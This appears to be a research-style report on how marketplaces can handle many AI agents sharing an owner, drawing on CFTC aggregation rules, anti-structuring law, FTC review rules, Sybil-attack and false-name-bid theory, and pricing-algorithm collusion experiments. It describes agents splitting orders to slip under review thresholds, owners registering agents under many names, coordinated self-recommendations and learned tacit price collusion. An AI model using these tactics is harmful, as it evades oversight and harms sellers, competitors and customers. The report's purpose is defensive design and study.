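Another exemption covers outside managers, whom the regulation calls independent account controllers. A fund or bank may hand its clients' accounts to such a manager and leave those positions out of its own total. The manager must trade without day-to-day direction, independently of the fund's other managers and without knowing their decisions. If the manager is an affiliate of the fund, the two must also develop and market their trading systems separately. Each manager is still subject to the ordinary limit, and the exemption does not apply in the final period before a physical-delivery contract expires.

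Both the 10% threshold and the exemptions have long been controversial. In 1988 the Chicago Board of Trade argued that ownership without control shouldn't count, and a trade association complained that a fund with several outside managers controls none of them. In response, the CFTC proposed the exemption for outside managers but kept the ownership test, reasoning that ownership is usually clear whereas control varies from case to case. When it revised the rule in 2016, it added that owners might use their stakes to influence trading indirectly.

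Critics of the 2016 revision worried that a group could set up many subsidiaries and declare them all independent. The CFTC told its staff to watch for this, and for trading patterns that suggest coordination after a group has claimed an exemption. But it allowed even wholly owned subsidiaries to qualify for the exemption, whereas the US Supreme Court in Copperweld treated a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one regardless of how they behaved. The CFTC reasoned that two companies that meet the conditions are no more able to move prices together than two unrelated companies. It also feared that aggregating too widely would force groups to coordinate trading they had previously kept separate.

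If a company must keep 20 AI agents under one spending ceiling, it has to track their combined spending, and a careless design would let each agent see the others' plans. To avoid this problem, the CFTC suggests that a parent company with three subsidiaries can give each of them 30% of the limit and keep 10% in reserve, so the subsidiaries need only report their totals at the end of the day. Similarly, a company with 20 purchasing agents and a combined ceiling of $100,000 could give each agent $4,500 and hold back $10,000. Because each agent would have its own limit, the agents wouldn't have to communicate and the company wouldn't have to prove that they don't.

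Anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add those positions together, even if an exemption would otherwise let them treat the accounts separately. This rule has no minimum stake, so an investor can't avoid it by taking a small share in each of several funds that all make the same trades. CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017) records the industry's objection that the CFTC never defined "substantially identical", which left fund managers unable to tell whether they were complying.

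Much of this system is not currently in use. The regulation requires most owners who want separate treatment to file a notice, with a senior officer's certificate that they meet the conditions. Industry groups warned that this would produce thousands of filings, some listing hundreds or thousands of companies that never trade futures. CFTC staff have waived the requirement since 2017, and Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025) reports that the current waiver lasts until the CFTC writes a new rule. For now, an owner files only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then has five business days. Staff will also enforce the provision on identical strategies only against people who use such strategies to evade the limits wilfully.

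According to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), traders do not currently file these notices, so the agency's estimates of the paperwork are hypothetical. Traders must still stay within the limits, but there is no record of how well routine certificates of independence work, so people who want to copy the scheme for AI agents should not assume that they do.

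### Cash deposits just under the threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Under a Bank Secrecy Act regulation, they must add together a person's cash deposits across all branches on one business day, and do the same for withdrawals. A bank must therefore report three $4,000 deposits made on the same day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

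In a 2012 ruling, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, told banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with a common owner are independent, which is the reverse of the CFTC's starting assumption. A bank may add the businesses together if it finds that they are not independent, for example because they share staff and an address, or because one keeps paying another's bills.

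A second provision bans structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid the report. It is a crime even if the money is legal. The best-known defendant, Waldemar Ratzlaf, brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 at each. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the jury hadn't had to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, so prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant intended to avoid the report, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

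Each provision covers cases the other misses. A bank must add transactions together whatever anyone's motive, but it can't do so if it doesn't know who is behind them. The offence of structuring covers a person who uses ten banks that know nothing of each other, but only if a prosecutor can prove the person's purpose.

Purpose is likely to be harder to prove with AI agents. Suppose six purchasing agents spend $10,000 each on one machine because each agent passes on whatever exceeds its spending limit. The owner may not know, and it is doubtful that a court would attribute a purpose to the agents. An offence modelled on structuring would probably not cover this case. A rule that adds up the purchases would cover it, if the marketplace knows who owns the agents. The offence would still be useful against an owner who registers agents under several names to hide their common ownership from the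 marketplace.

### Reviews by insiders

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, adopted a rule on consumer reviews and testimonials. The rule deals with praise from insiders mainly by requiring disclosure. An officer or manager who reviews the company's own products without clearly stating the relationship breaks the rule. The company can also be responsible for testimonials from its employees and agents (here, people who legally act for it), and managers can be responsible for reviews they solicit from staff or close relatives that don't disclose the relationship.

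A separate provision bars a business from misrepresenting a site or organisation that it controls, owns or operates as a source of independent opinions on a category that includes its own products. A mattress maker that runs a site ranking mattresses probably could not call it independent, even if the site had its own editors and office.

For the FTC, it is enough that readers would give the manager's review less weight if they knew who wrote it, even if the manager sincerely likes the product. The same reasoning applies when agent 8 recommends agent 3 to a seller, although a rule about consumer reviews may not cover ratings that software agents give each other in a business marketplace.

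Disclosure is less reliable with software than with human readers. A person who sees "written by the company's sales manager" can discount the review, but a marketplace's ranking software may average 12 ratings from one owner into a score without accounting for the label. The disclosure would have to be in a form the software uses, or the marketplace would have to count the 12 ratings as one.

### The rules side by side

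| Rule | What links the parties | Who has to prove what | How to earn separate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public tenders | A relationship that influenced the bids | The authority needs evidence to raise doubts; bidders must then have a chance to answer | Prepare each bid independently and be able to show it |
| FINRA Rule 5210 | Being in the same smallest unit of effective internal controls | The firm has to rebut the presumption | Information barriers, different supervisors or other independent operation |
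| CFTC position limits | Control of trading, 10% ownership, an agreement or substantially identical strategies | The owner has to show that it meets an exemption, at present only on request | Separate knowledge, systems and decision-makers; no exemption for identical strategies |
| US cash reports | The bank's knowledge that same-day transactions are by or for one person | The bank decides, starting from a presumption that separate companies are independent | Run the businesses separately in practice |
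| US structuring offence | An intention to avoid the report | The prosecutor has to prove the intention | None needed without that intention |
| FTC review rule | An insider's relationship to the business, or the business's control of a review site | The FTC has to prove the violation | Disclose the relationship; independence is no substitute |

### What an owner of AI agents could prove

Information barriers are the condition an owner of AI agents could meet most easily. Human traders can talk in private without their compliance department knowing, but an owner can record every message an agent sends or receives and every document it opens. The owner can also give each agent its own files, memory and passwords, so that the head office's agents and the factory's agents share no storage. Because the owner keeps the records and could alter them, they are more reliable if an outside hosting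 company holds a copy.

The barrier also has to cover indirect ways of sharing information, such as supervision and retraining. The CFTC doesn't object if a parent sees a subsidiary's end-of-day positions to monitor credit, as long as nobody can infer the trading strategy from them, but watching positions develop in real time could count as knowledge of trading decisions. By this standard, a supervising agent that watches both groups' orders live and can send instructions to either would breach the barrier. Retraining might breach it too. If a company trains the next version of a shared model on the logs of all 20 agents, each agent may start work with something learned from the others' past dealings, even though they have never exchanged files.

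Separate decision-makers are harder to define. If different managers write the instructions for the two groups, and neither can change the other's, the company can prove this with its access records. That would largely satisfy FINRA, which asks who manages and supervises the algorithms. It might not satisfy the CFTC, which forbids the two sides from sharing employees who control trading decisions. A language model isn't an employee, but if the same model chooses the trades on both sides, it does the job of the shared employees the rule forbids.

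The ban on shared employees presumably exists because an employee brings both knowledge and habits of judgment to each job. Two separately run copies of a model share only the habits. Neither has access to the other's orders unless something connects them, but they may react to a price change in the same way at the same moment. They can therefore pass a test based on information barriers but fail one based on independent systems. The CFTC accepts that the two groups may use common systems for routine work such as entering orders, so an owner could reasonably use one model to fill in forms for both. Using it to decide what both groups buy is much harder to reconcile with "separately developed and independent" systems. Wording the two sets of instructions differently would do little to change that.

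If two copies of an agent arrive at the same price without any contact, their bids could stand under the European tender rule because neither influenced the other, but the CFTC's provision on identical strategies would count the copies as one if a single person controlled both. The CFTC's approach makes more sense for a limit on how much money one owner can put at risk, because the loss is just as large when the copies make the same mistake independently. It would be too harsh as a general rule on sanctions, since one copy may have broken a rule that the other never had occasion to break. A marketplace that adopted it would also need a better definition of identical strategies than the CFTC's, since hardly any two agents have exactly the same instructions, tools and history.

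Owners of AI agents could also produce evidence that bus companies can't. If a marketplace suspects that agent 8 influenced agent 3's bid, the owner can run agent 3 again on the same task without agent 8's message and compare the results. The owner would have to repeat this many times because language models can give different answers to the same request. The developer would also have to keep the old version of the model available. Even so, this test addresses the question in the Lloyd's case more directly than a written confidentiality policy does.

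Most owners will not want to do any of this for every agent, particularly when agents can start other agents within seconds. The CFTC's move away from routine notices suggests asking for proof only when it would affect the outcome. The agency notes that separate treatment matters only to a group whose members are each under the limit but together exceed it. A marketplace could automatically add up the purchases of co-owned agents and ask for evidence of independence only from an owner whose total exceeds the limit. It would still have to know which agents share an owner, and it should probably ask, since related bidders in Ecoservice had no duty to disclose their links unprompted.

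## What theory says about one party with many identities

A marketplace can ask its members which agents share an owner, but an owner who wants to evade a limit has a strong incentive to lie. Computer scientists and economists have worked out how much the marketplace can do when it can't trust the answer. Most of their proofs predate today's AI agents and concern computers on a network or bidders in an online auction. Their assumption that creating a new identity takes almost no money or effort fits AI agents even better, since a company can copy an agent in seconds.

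### Telling identities apart

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about networks of computers that store files and do work for one another. Such a network keeps several copies of each file so that no single machine can destroy it. The copies give no protection if one party joins under several names and ends up holding them all.

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, chose a model that favours the defender. In it, every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and participants can use cryptography. Each participant can tie an identity to a secret key so that nobody else can forge that identity. Others can then check that today's message comes from whoever sent yesterday's, but they can't tell from the keys alone whether two keys belong to two parties, because anyone can make a second key.

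Without a trusted authority, two identities can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone. Suppose a marketplace sends every agent a computational puzzle at the same time and allows one minute for the answer. The smallest honest business has one server, which needs the full minute to solve one puzzle. A company with 20 such servers can pass as 20 businesses. If the marketplace instead tests newcomers one at a time, the company can reuse a single server for every test and register as many identities as it likes.

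Recommendations from existing members don't solve the problem. If the marketplace admits any agent that three members vouch for, a company that gets three agents in can use them to admit any number of others. Even honest members can admit duplicates if they test newcomers at different times. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs 50 recommendations. A company with one server can approach 20 separate groups of 50 members under 20 names, and each group will honestly vouch for the name it tested.

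Douceur concludes that members can tell distinct parties apart only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and a newcomer needs more recommendations than there are dishonest parties in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They seem no more realistic for AI agents, whose owners range from one-person shops to companies that can rent thousands of servers for an hour. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, do not help in a marketplace whose legitimate members are computer programs.

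The proof allows for a trusted authority, and some systems implicitly depend on one. Douceur mentions a storage system that identifies machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relies on the body that allocates those addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 later papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

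*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) applies the problem to AI agents. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run many copies at once, so nobody can enforce a limit of one copy without tying it to particular hardware. Even then, the marketplace would count machines rather than owners. An authority that checks passports has a similar weakness, because an owner can ask a friend to register (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024, *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*).

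A strict rule on co-owned agents may also encourage owners to hide which agents they own. Suppose each registered owner can spend up to $10,000 without review. A company that openly registers 20 agents could spend $10,000 without review, while one that registers them under 20 names could spend $200,000.

### Bidding under two names

A marketplace can also adopt rules under which using extra names brings no advantage, so it doesn't need to know who owns each name. Economists call such rules false-name-proof. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed how hard it is to write them for auctions that sell several goods at once, where bidders may want the goods as a set.

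They examined the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which economists admire because a bidder with one name does best by bidding what the goods are worth to it. The auctioneer gives the goods to whichever bidders value them most in total. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays for a given set of goods, so it gains nothing by bidding less than they are worth to it.

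Suppose a rival values a pair of machine parts at $10 but has no use for just one. The company values each part at $6, so the pair is worth $12 to it. If the company bids under one name, it wins both parts and pays $10, the value the rival would otherwise have received.

Now the company sends two agents under different names, and each bids $6 for one part. Without the first agent, the other bidders would get at most $10 of value, with the rival taking the pair. With the first agent there, they get $6, the value of the second agent's part. The auctioneer counts the second agent as a separate party, so it charges the first agent the $4 difference for the others' loss. The same calculation applies to the second agent, so the company pays $8 in all.

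If both agents bid $10, the company pays nothing. The other bidders get a total value of $10 whether or not the first agent takes part, because the second agent claims to value its part at $10. The auctioneer therefore calculates no loss to charge for, even though the rival has lost the pair.

| How the company bids | What it pays | Gain on parts worth $12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One name, $12 for the pair | $10 | $2 |
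| Two names, $6 for one part each | $8 | $4 |
| Two names, $10 for one part each | $0 | $12 |

But bidding $10 for something worth $6 is risky. If two more bidders had each offered $9 for one of the parts, the company would have paid $18 for goods worth $12, so it has to know roughly what the others will bid.

Using two names can also backfire even when neither agent exaggerates its bid. Suppose the rival instead wants only one part, doesn't care which, and would pay $5 for it. Under one name, the company wins both parts and pays $5, the amount the rival loses. Under two names, each agent pays $5 for keeping the rival from a part, so the company pays $10.

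Yokoo and colleagues found that extra names never help if a new bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds, for instance, when the goods are identical and no bidder values an additional one more than the one before. A company buying office chairs would usually gain nothing by splitting its bid across several names in such an auction, but it might if it were bidding against a rival that needed a complete set.

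They also proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always be efficient, meaning that the goods go to whoever values them most. The proof has three steps, which are easier to follow with numbers.

- Two unrelated buyers each value one part at $10, and a rival values the pair at $14. An efficient auction gives the parts to the two buyers. Each would still have won by claiming a value just above $4, so the auctioneer can't charge either of them much more than $4 without giving them a reason to understate.
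- A single company that values each part at $10 must therefore be able to buy both for about $8. If the auctioneer charged more, the company would pose as the two buyers.
- A company that values each part at only $6 ought to lose to the rival, since $12 is less than $14. But it can claim to value them at $10 each, win, and pay about $8 for goods worth $12.

Any repair has a drawback. For example, the auctioneer could sell the pair as a single lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Extra names would then be useless, but two buyers who each want one part could no longer outbid the rival together. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. In a family of auctions where bidders have budgets, a party does at least as well under one merged identity as under any of a broad class of Sybil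 strategies.

For a single good, Pan and colleagues proved that the second-price auction is the only rule under which bidders gain nothing from extra identities and that also meets four ordinary requirements: the good always goes to someone, the rule treats bidders alike, honest bidding is best, and a bidder with no use for the good pays nothing. Lotteries fail because a second identity gives its owner a second chance to win. Concert organisers who cap tickets per buyer, so that fans with less money get a chance, have the same problem when resellers buy under several names. A marketplace that can't identify owners may have to give up rules that would otherwise seem fairer.

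Removing the incentive to use extra identities can greatly reduce what honest participants receive. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) describes a way to share a reward in which everyone's share halves whenever another identity joins. Someone who adds a second identity gets two shares of half the size and gains nothing. But if 20 honest participants share $1 million this way, they receive about $38 in total.

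False names also weaken voting. Conitzer and Yokoo's *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010) reports that when voters can freely create extra names and there are two options, the best available rule is to adopt an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flip a coin. Under this rule, one vote against 100 is enough to force the coin flip.

Charging a fee for each identity can discourage an owner from creating extra ones. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, until a lead of 50 votes makes the win certain. An owner with $1,000 at stake would gain only $10 on average from another vote, so a registration fee above $10 would cost more than the extra identity is worth.

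The marketplace can also check a few owners instead of all of them. Suppose 12 agents vote to approve a supplier and five vote against. Conitzer and Yokoo would have the marketplace ask six of the 12 supporters to identify themselves. If six different owners come forward, the approval stands, because they outnumber the opponents even if all five are genuine. If any of the six don't respond, the marketplace removes their votes and starts again. An owner with several agents can answer for only one of them, so it gains nothing by voting more than once. This method requires fewer checks than registering everybody, although somebody still has to verify the identities.

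Disposable names can also let an owner escape its debts. In another of their examples, one bidder offers $100 for goods A and B together, and a second offers $40 for A. A third wants only B, which is worth $20 to it, and would lose if it bid honestly. Instead, it bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. Both names win. The first owes $40 and the second owes nothing, so the bidder abandons the first name and keeps B for free. If an owner is liable for every name it uses, the bidder must pay the $40, which is $20 more than B is worth to it.

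### Splitting an order

Most limits on agents are simpler than auctions. They impose some burden on each purchase, such as a fee, a delay or a human review, according to its size. Write f(x) for the burden on a purchase of x dollars. An owner who divides the purchase equally among n agents bears the burden on a smaller purchase n times, so splitting pays when

n × f(x/n) < f(x).

In the earlier example of a $60,000 machinery order and a $10,000 ceiling per agent, suppose a review costs the company $500 in staff time and delay. One agent that places the whole order triggers a review, so f(60,000) is $500. If seven agents split the order equally, each part is about $8,571, which is below the ceiling. f is then zero for every part, so splitting saves the company $500.

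Splitting an order may cost money. If the seller takes 2% off orders above $50,000, a company that splits a $60,000 order loses a $1,200 discount to avoid a $500 review. But few owners would notice the loss if their agents passed on excess orders automatically.

A marketplace could look for a burden that is the same whether or not the owner splits the order, such as a flat 1% charge, which costs $600 either way. A charge of 1% on the first $10,000 and 5% on the rest costs $2,600 for the single order but only $600 for the seven parts. A flat fee per purchase penalises splitting, but it also penalises companies that really do make many small purchases.

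Only a proportional charge stays the same in total however an amount is split into equal parts. If f(x) is the burden on an amount x, and n × f(x/n) equals f(x) for every amount and every number of parts, then the burden on $60,000 must be 60,000 times the burden on $1, and likewise for other amounts, provided the burden has no sudden jumps. A review threshold creates a sudden jump, so one that applies to each agent separately will always reward some splits, wherever the marketplace sets it.

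An older result of the same kind concerns dividing a bankrupt firm's assets, so it applies to awards rather than charges. Given some further fairness conditions, paying creditors in proportion to their claims is the only rule under which they gain nothing by splitting or merging those claims. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace this result to the economist Barry O'Neill in 1982.

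Suppose two creditors each claim $100 and only $100 is left. Each gets $50. If the first splits its claim among four affiliates that claim $25 each, proportional division still gives them $50 in total. Equal division would pay each of the five claimants $20, so the first creditor's group would collect $80. Equal losses would take $20 from each claim, leaving the group with only $20. A marketplace that rations a scarce good equally among agents is using equal division and can expect owners to add agents.

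Rewards must be set so that an owner collects no more under several names than it would under one. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) uses a version of this condition for rewards paid along a chain of participants, where one participant might pose as two neighbouring ones.

Splitting an order can also reduce the chance that any of it is randomly reviewed. If the chance of review is proportional to size, the $60,000 order might have a 60% chance and each of the seven parts about 8.6%. The expected number of reviews is the same, but the chance of at least one falls from 60% to about 47%. The marketplace could avoid this by selecting each dollar independently with the same small probability and reviewing any purchase that contains a selected dollar. Even so, a reviewer who sees only an $8,571 purchase may not realise that it is one-seventh of a machine.

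The direct solution is to apply the threshold to the combined order. The company then faces the $500 review however many agents it uses, and small unrelated purchases remain exempt. But the marketplace must know which purchases belong together, and it can't determine this from the owner's name alone. If each of the 20 agents buys $3,000 worth of unrelated supplies, the total is also $60,000, even though the company hasn't split an order.

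### What 20 recommendations are worth

When 20 agents recommend a supplier, a buyer would like to know how much more this means than one recommendation. The answer depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then n recommendations carry as much information as

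n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones.

The formula comes from comparing averages. If the error in one report has variance v (a measure of how widely it scatters), the average of m independent reports has error variance v/m. For n correlated reports, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n, because shared errors don't cancel out. Setting the two equal gives m, the number of independent reports that would be as accurate as the n correlated ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a similar comparison for human experts by Clemen and Winkler (1985) in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

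Suppose r is 0.8 for the company's 20 purchasing agents, perhaps because they share a model and a list of past suppliers. Their 20 recommendations are worth 20/16.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. Adding agents hardly helps, since even a million would be worth no more than 1.25. Five agents with an r of 0.1 would be worth about 3.6.

The 0.8 is only an assumption, but researchers have measured correlations for AI models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven developers judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote got 72.0% right, against 71.8% for the best single model.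 With the same individual error patterns but independent errors, a majority vote would have reached about 94%.

All nine models were wrong in 51 cases, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli used models that developers have since replaced, and judging sentences differs from judging suppliers, so a marketplace would have to measure how similar its own agents' errors are.

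Most pairs of Kohli's nine models came from different developers, but this made little difference. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In both studies, most of the correlation remained when the models came from different developers.

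Neither study compared agents that share an owner with agents that don't. But rival companies' agents share blind spots when they run the same model, so there is no reason to expect their honest mistakes to differ much more than those of agents within one company.

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) simulated 100 agents that voted on which contributions to accept into a shared knowledge base. Hiding everyone's vote until all had voted improved precision by more than eight percentage points, the largest effect of any single safeguard. Hiding votes stops agents from copying each other, but it can't remove mistakes that they would have made separately.

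Some of the company's agents may be more alike than others. Suppose the ten at head office have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, as do the ten at the factory, but the correlation between the two groups is only 0.2. Together, the 20 agents are worth about two independent recommendations. Counting them as one would discard some information, but far less than counting them as 20 would falsely add.

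### When an owner's agents pursue different goals

The auction and splitting results assume that one party decides what all its identities do and cares only about the total. Pan and colleagues distinguish Sybils, which have the same preferences, from colluders, which generally have different ones. A company's purchasing agents could fit either description.

Economists study such cases with principal-agent theory. The principal is whoever delegates a task, and the "agent", in this older sense, is whoever carries it out. Problems arise when their interests differ and the principal can't observe everything the agent does or knows. For example, a salesperson on commission may offer too large a discount because the commission depends on closing the sale and the employer bears the cost.

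AI agents don't need wages or prefer less work, so some of the textbook reasons for conflict disappear. An owner can also read an agent's logs and rewrite its instructions, which no employer can do with a salesperson. But the instructions may still put the agents in conflict with each other. Suppose a company tells each agent to minimise the cost of its own orders, and a supplier offers 10% off to the day's first customer. If one agent places a $500 order seconds before another places a $9,000 order, the company saves $50 instead of $900, even though both agents followed their instructions.

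The same thing can happen in a second-price auction. If head office's agent bids $12 for the pair of parts, the factory's agent bids $11 for the same pair, and the outside rival bids $10, the company pays $11 instead of $10 because its own agents bid against each other.

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by who governs them. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them without asking anyone. A large part of their study still covers failures that arise from interactions between these agents. An owner's control over each individual agent is therefore weak evidence that the group does what the owner would choose.

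If co-owned agents are closer to colluders than to Sybils, the marketplace may need different defences, because a rule that stops one kind of manipulation may not stop the other. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. Genuine bidders can't misreport as a group in a way that helps one without hurting another, but one bidder can improve its chances by entering several times under false names. Yokoo and colleagues also describe an auction in which bidders gain nothing from false names, but two genuine bidders who would otherwise each pay $8 can pay nothing by hiding their interest in each other's preferred good.

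Splitting a purchase depends on whether someone or something directs the agents towards a common end. Seven agents with different owners can split the purchase of a $60,000 machine if one contractor instructs them all. Twenty agents that share an owner but have separate budgets may never split a purchase. A marketplace could add together purchases from one seller that go to the same address within a few hours, whoever owns the agents. An overall cap on an owner's debts would still have to cover all of that owner's agents.

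Ownership is still a useful warning sign, because the owner is usually the party best able to direct several agents together. The owner can also do this at short notice, which complicates the case for judging recommendations by correlation alone. Suppose the company's 20 agents have rated outside suppliers for a year with a correlation of only 0.2. By the formula, 20 such ratings are worth about 4.2 independent ones. If the company then tells all 20 agents to praise its own new agent, the old correlation no longer applies.

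The formula also measures only how much errors scatter, and assumes that they don't all lean in one direction. Twenty recommendations written on the owner's orders may be worth less than one honest recommendation, because they would have been favourable whatever the new agent was like. A marketplace could therefore weight the company's agents by their measured correlation when they rate strangers, and ignore their ratings of each other.

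## Experiments in which pricing algorithms learn to coordinate

An owner can direct several agents toward a shared goal, but agents with different owners may also coordinate without anyone directing them. Economists and computer scientists study this by letting pricing programs run simulated shops that compete for the same customers. Each program tries to earn as much as possible for its own shop, and in most of the experiments it can't send messages to the others. Even so, prices often settle well above the competitive level.

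Researchers judge how high the prices are by comparing the shops' profits with what a single owner of all the shops would earn. The experiments therefore show how much separately owned agents can behave like co-owned ones.

### How Q-learning works

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known of these experiments. The programs used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

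A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit the program will earn if it takes that action in that situation and chooses well from then on. Later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones.

In the main version of the experiment, two shops choose among 15 prices. A situation is the pair of prices they charged in the previous round, so each program's table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. In each round, the program finds the row for the last two prices, normally picks the price with the highest number, and sees how much it earns. It then corrects the cell it has just used:

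new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest number in the next row)

The learning rate α determines how much one result changes the estimate. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit of profit in the next round.

Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, as in the researchers' most detailed analysis. Both shops charged 1.80 in the last round, and one program now tries 1.60, for which its estimate is 6.50. It earns 0.36, slightly more than the 0.33 it would have earned by staying at 1.80. If the highest estimate in the next row is only 6.30, the result is worth 0.36 + 0.95 × 6.30, or about 6.35, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × 6.35, or about 6.48. The price cut raised the program's profit in that round, but the program now rates it slightly lower because of the situation it led to.

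A program that always picked the price with the highest estimated payoff might never retry one that had once done badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore made their programs choose every price at random at first, then make random choices less and less often. In the detailed analysis, fewer than 2% of choices were still random after a million rounds.

The procedure does not refer to competition or cooperation. The program starts with no information about how customers respond to prices, and it uses the rival's last price like any other input.

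### What a single owner would earn

The two shops sell similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make. A shop that lowers its price attracts some but not all of the other's customers. In every round, the shops set their prices at the same time, make their sales and then see both prices. Economists call this a repeated Bertrand game.

At the competitive price, neither shop could earn more in the current round by changing its price alone. In this market that price is about 1.47, and each shop earns 0.22. The monopoly price, about 1.93, gives the two shops the highest combined profit, and each earns 0.34.

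A common owner would choose the monopoly price because it would consider how a price cut harms its other shop. In the example above, cutting the price from 1.80 to 1.60 gains one shop about 0.04 but costs the other about 0.11. A separate owner would be tempted to make the cut, but a common owner would lose money.

Calvano and colleagues measure where the shops' average profit falls between these two benchmarks:

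D = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

D is 0 if the shops earn what competitors would, and 1 (or 100%) if they earn what a common owner would. If both charge 1.80, D is about 90%. A common owner could reach 100% by giving both programs the price that maximizes their combined profit, but separate programs have to learn to charge it.

### What happens after a price cut

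Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They usually stopped a session once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random experimentation, the average D was between 70% and 90%, even though the programs had not been instructed to cooperate.

To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts reduced the cutter's long-run profit, typically by 3–4%.

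Economists call such behaviour a reward-punishment scheme, because each seller keeps its price high as long as the other does and retaliates against a cut. The scheme requires sellers to remember past prices and give some weight to future profits. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When they made the programs give much less weight to future profits, D fell to 16%, and most of that could have come from the gaps between the 15 permitted prices.

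D was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell to 71% when one of two sellers had far lower costs than the other, and to below 60% when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market. Older experiments with human sellers found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. In some newer ones, though, three or four people have done about as well as the programs.

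But the programs learned very slowly. With settings in the middle of the researchers' range, prices took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take about 16 years. Prices began to rise well before the programs finished learning, but few businesses would accept even a year of partly random prices.

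A business could train its program in a simulation before using it in the market. Calvano and colleagues tested whether this would help by pairing trained programs with new partners. D fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. D then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original training time. A software company could try to avoid this drop by training copies of a program together and selling them to competing shops. But the real market would also have to resemble the simulation, and Eschenbaum and colleagues (reviewed by Bichler and colleagues) found that high prices broke down when trained programs moved from the simulation to the market.

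### Learned punishment or a by-product of the learning rule

Programs can raise prices without having learned to punish price cuts. In a 2008 experiment, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and they did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Programs like that could not have been punishing each other, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

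Researchers call collusion "genuine" if the programs keep prices high by punishing undercutting, and "spurious" if they have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Some economists reserve the word "collusion" for the genuine kind. Others argue that customers pay the same high price either way.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows how spurious collusion can arise in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose a high or a low price in every round. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both choose high and 0.3 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The players are bandits, simple learning programs that record only what each price has earned them. They have no information about the other player's choices, or even its existence.

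If both players use the same program, with no random element, and start with the same information, they make the same choice in every round. Each earns 0.6 from the high price and 0.3 from the low price, so both settle on the high price. Neither learns that undercutting would earn 1, because whenever one tries the low price, the other does too.

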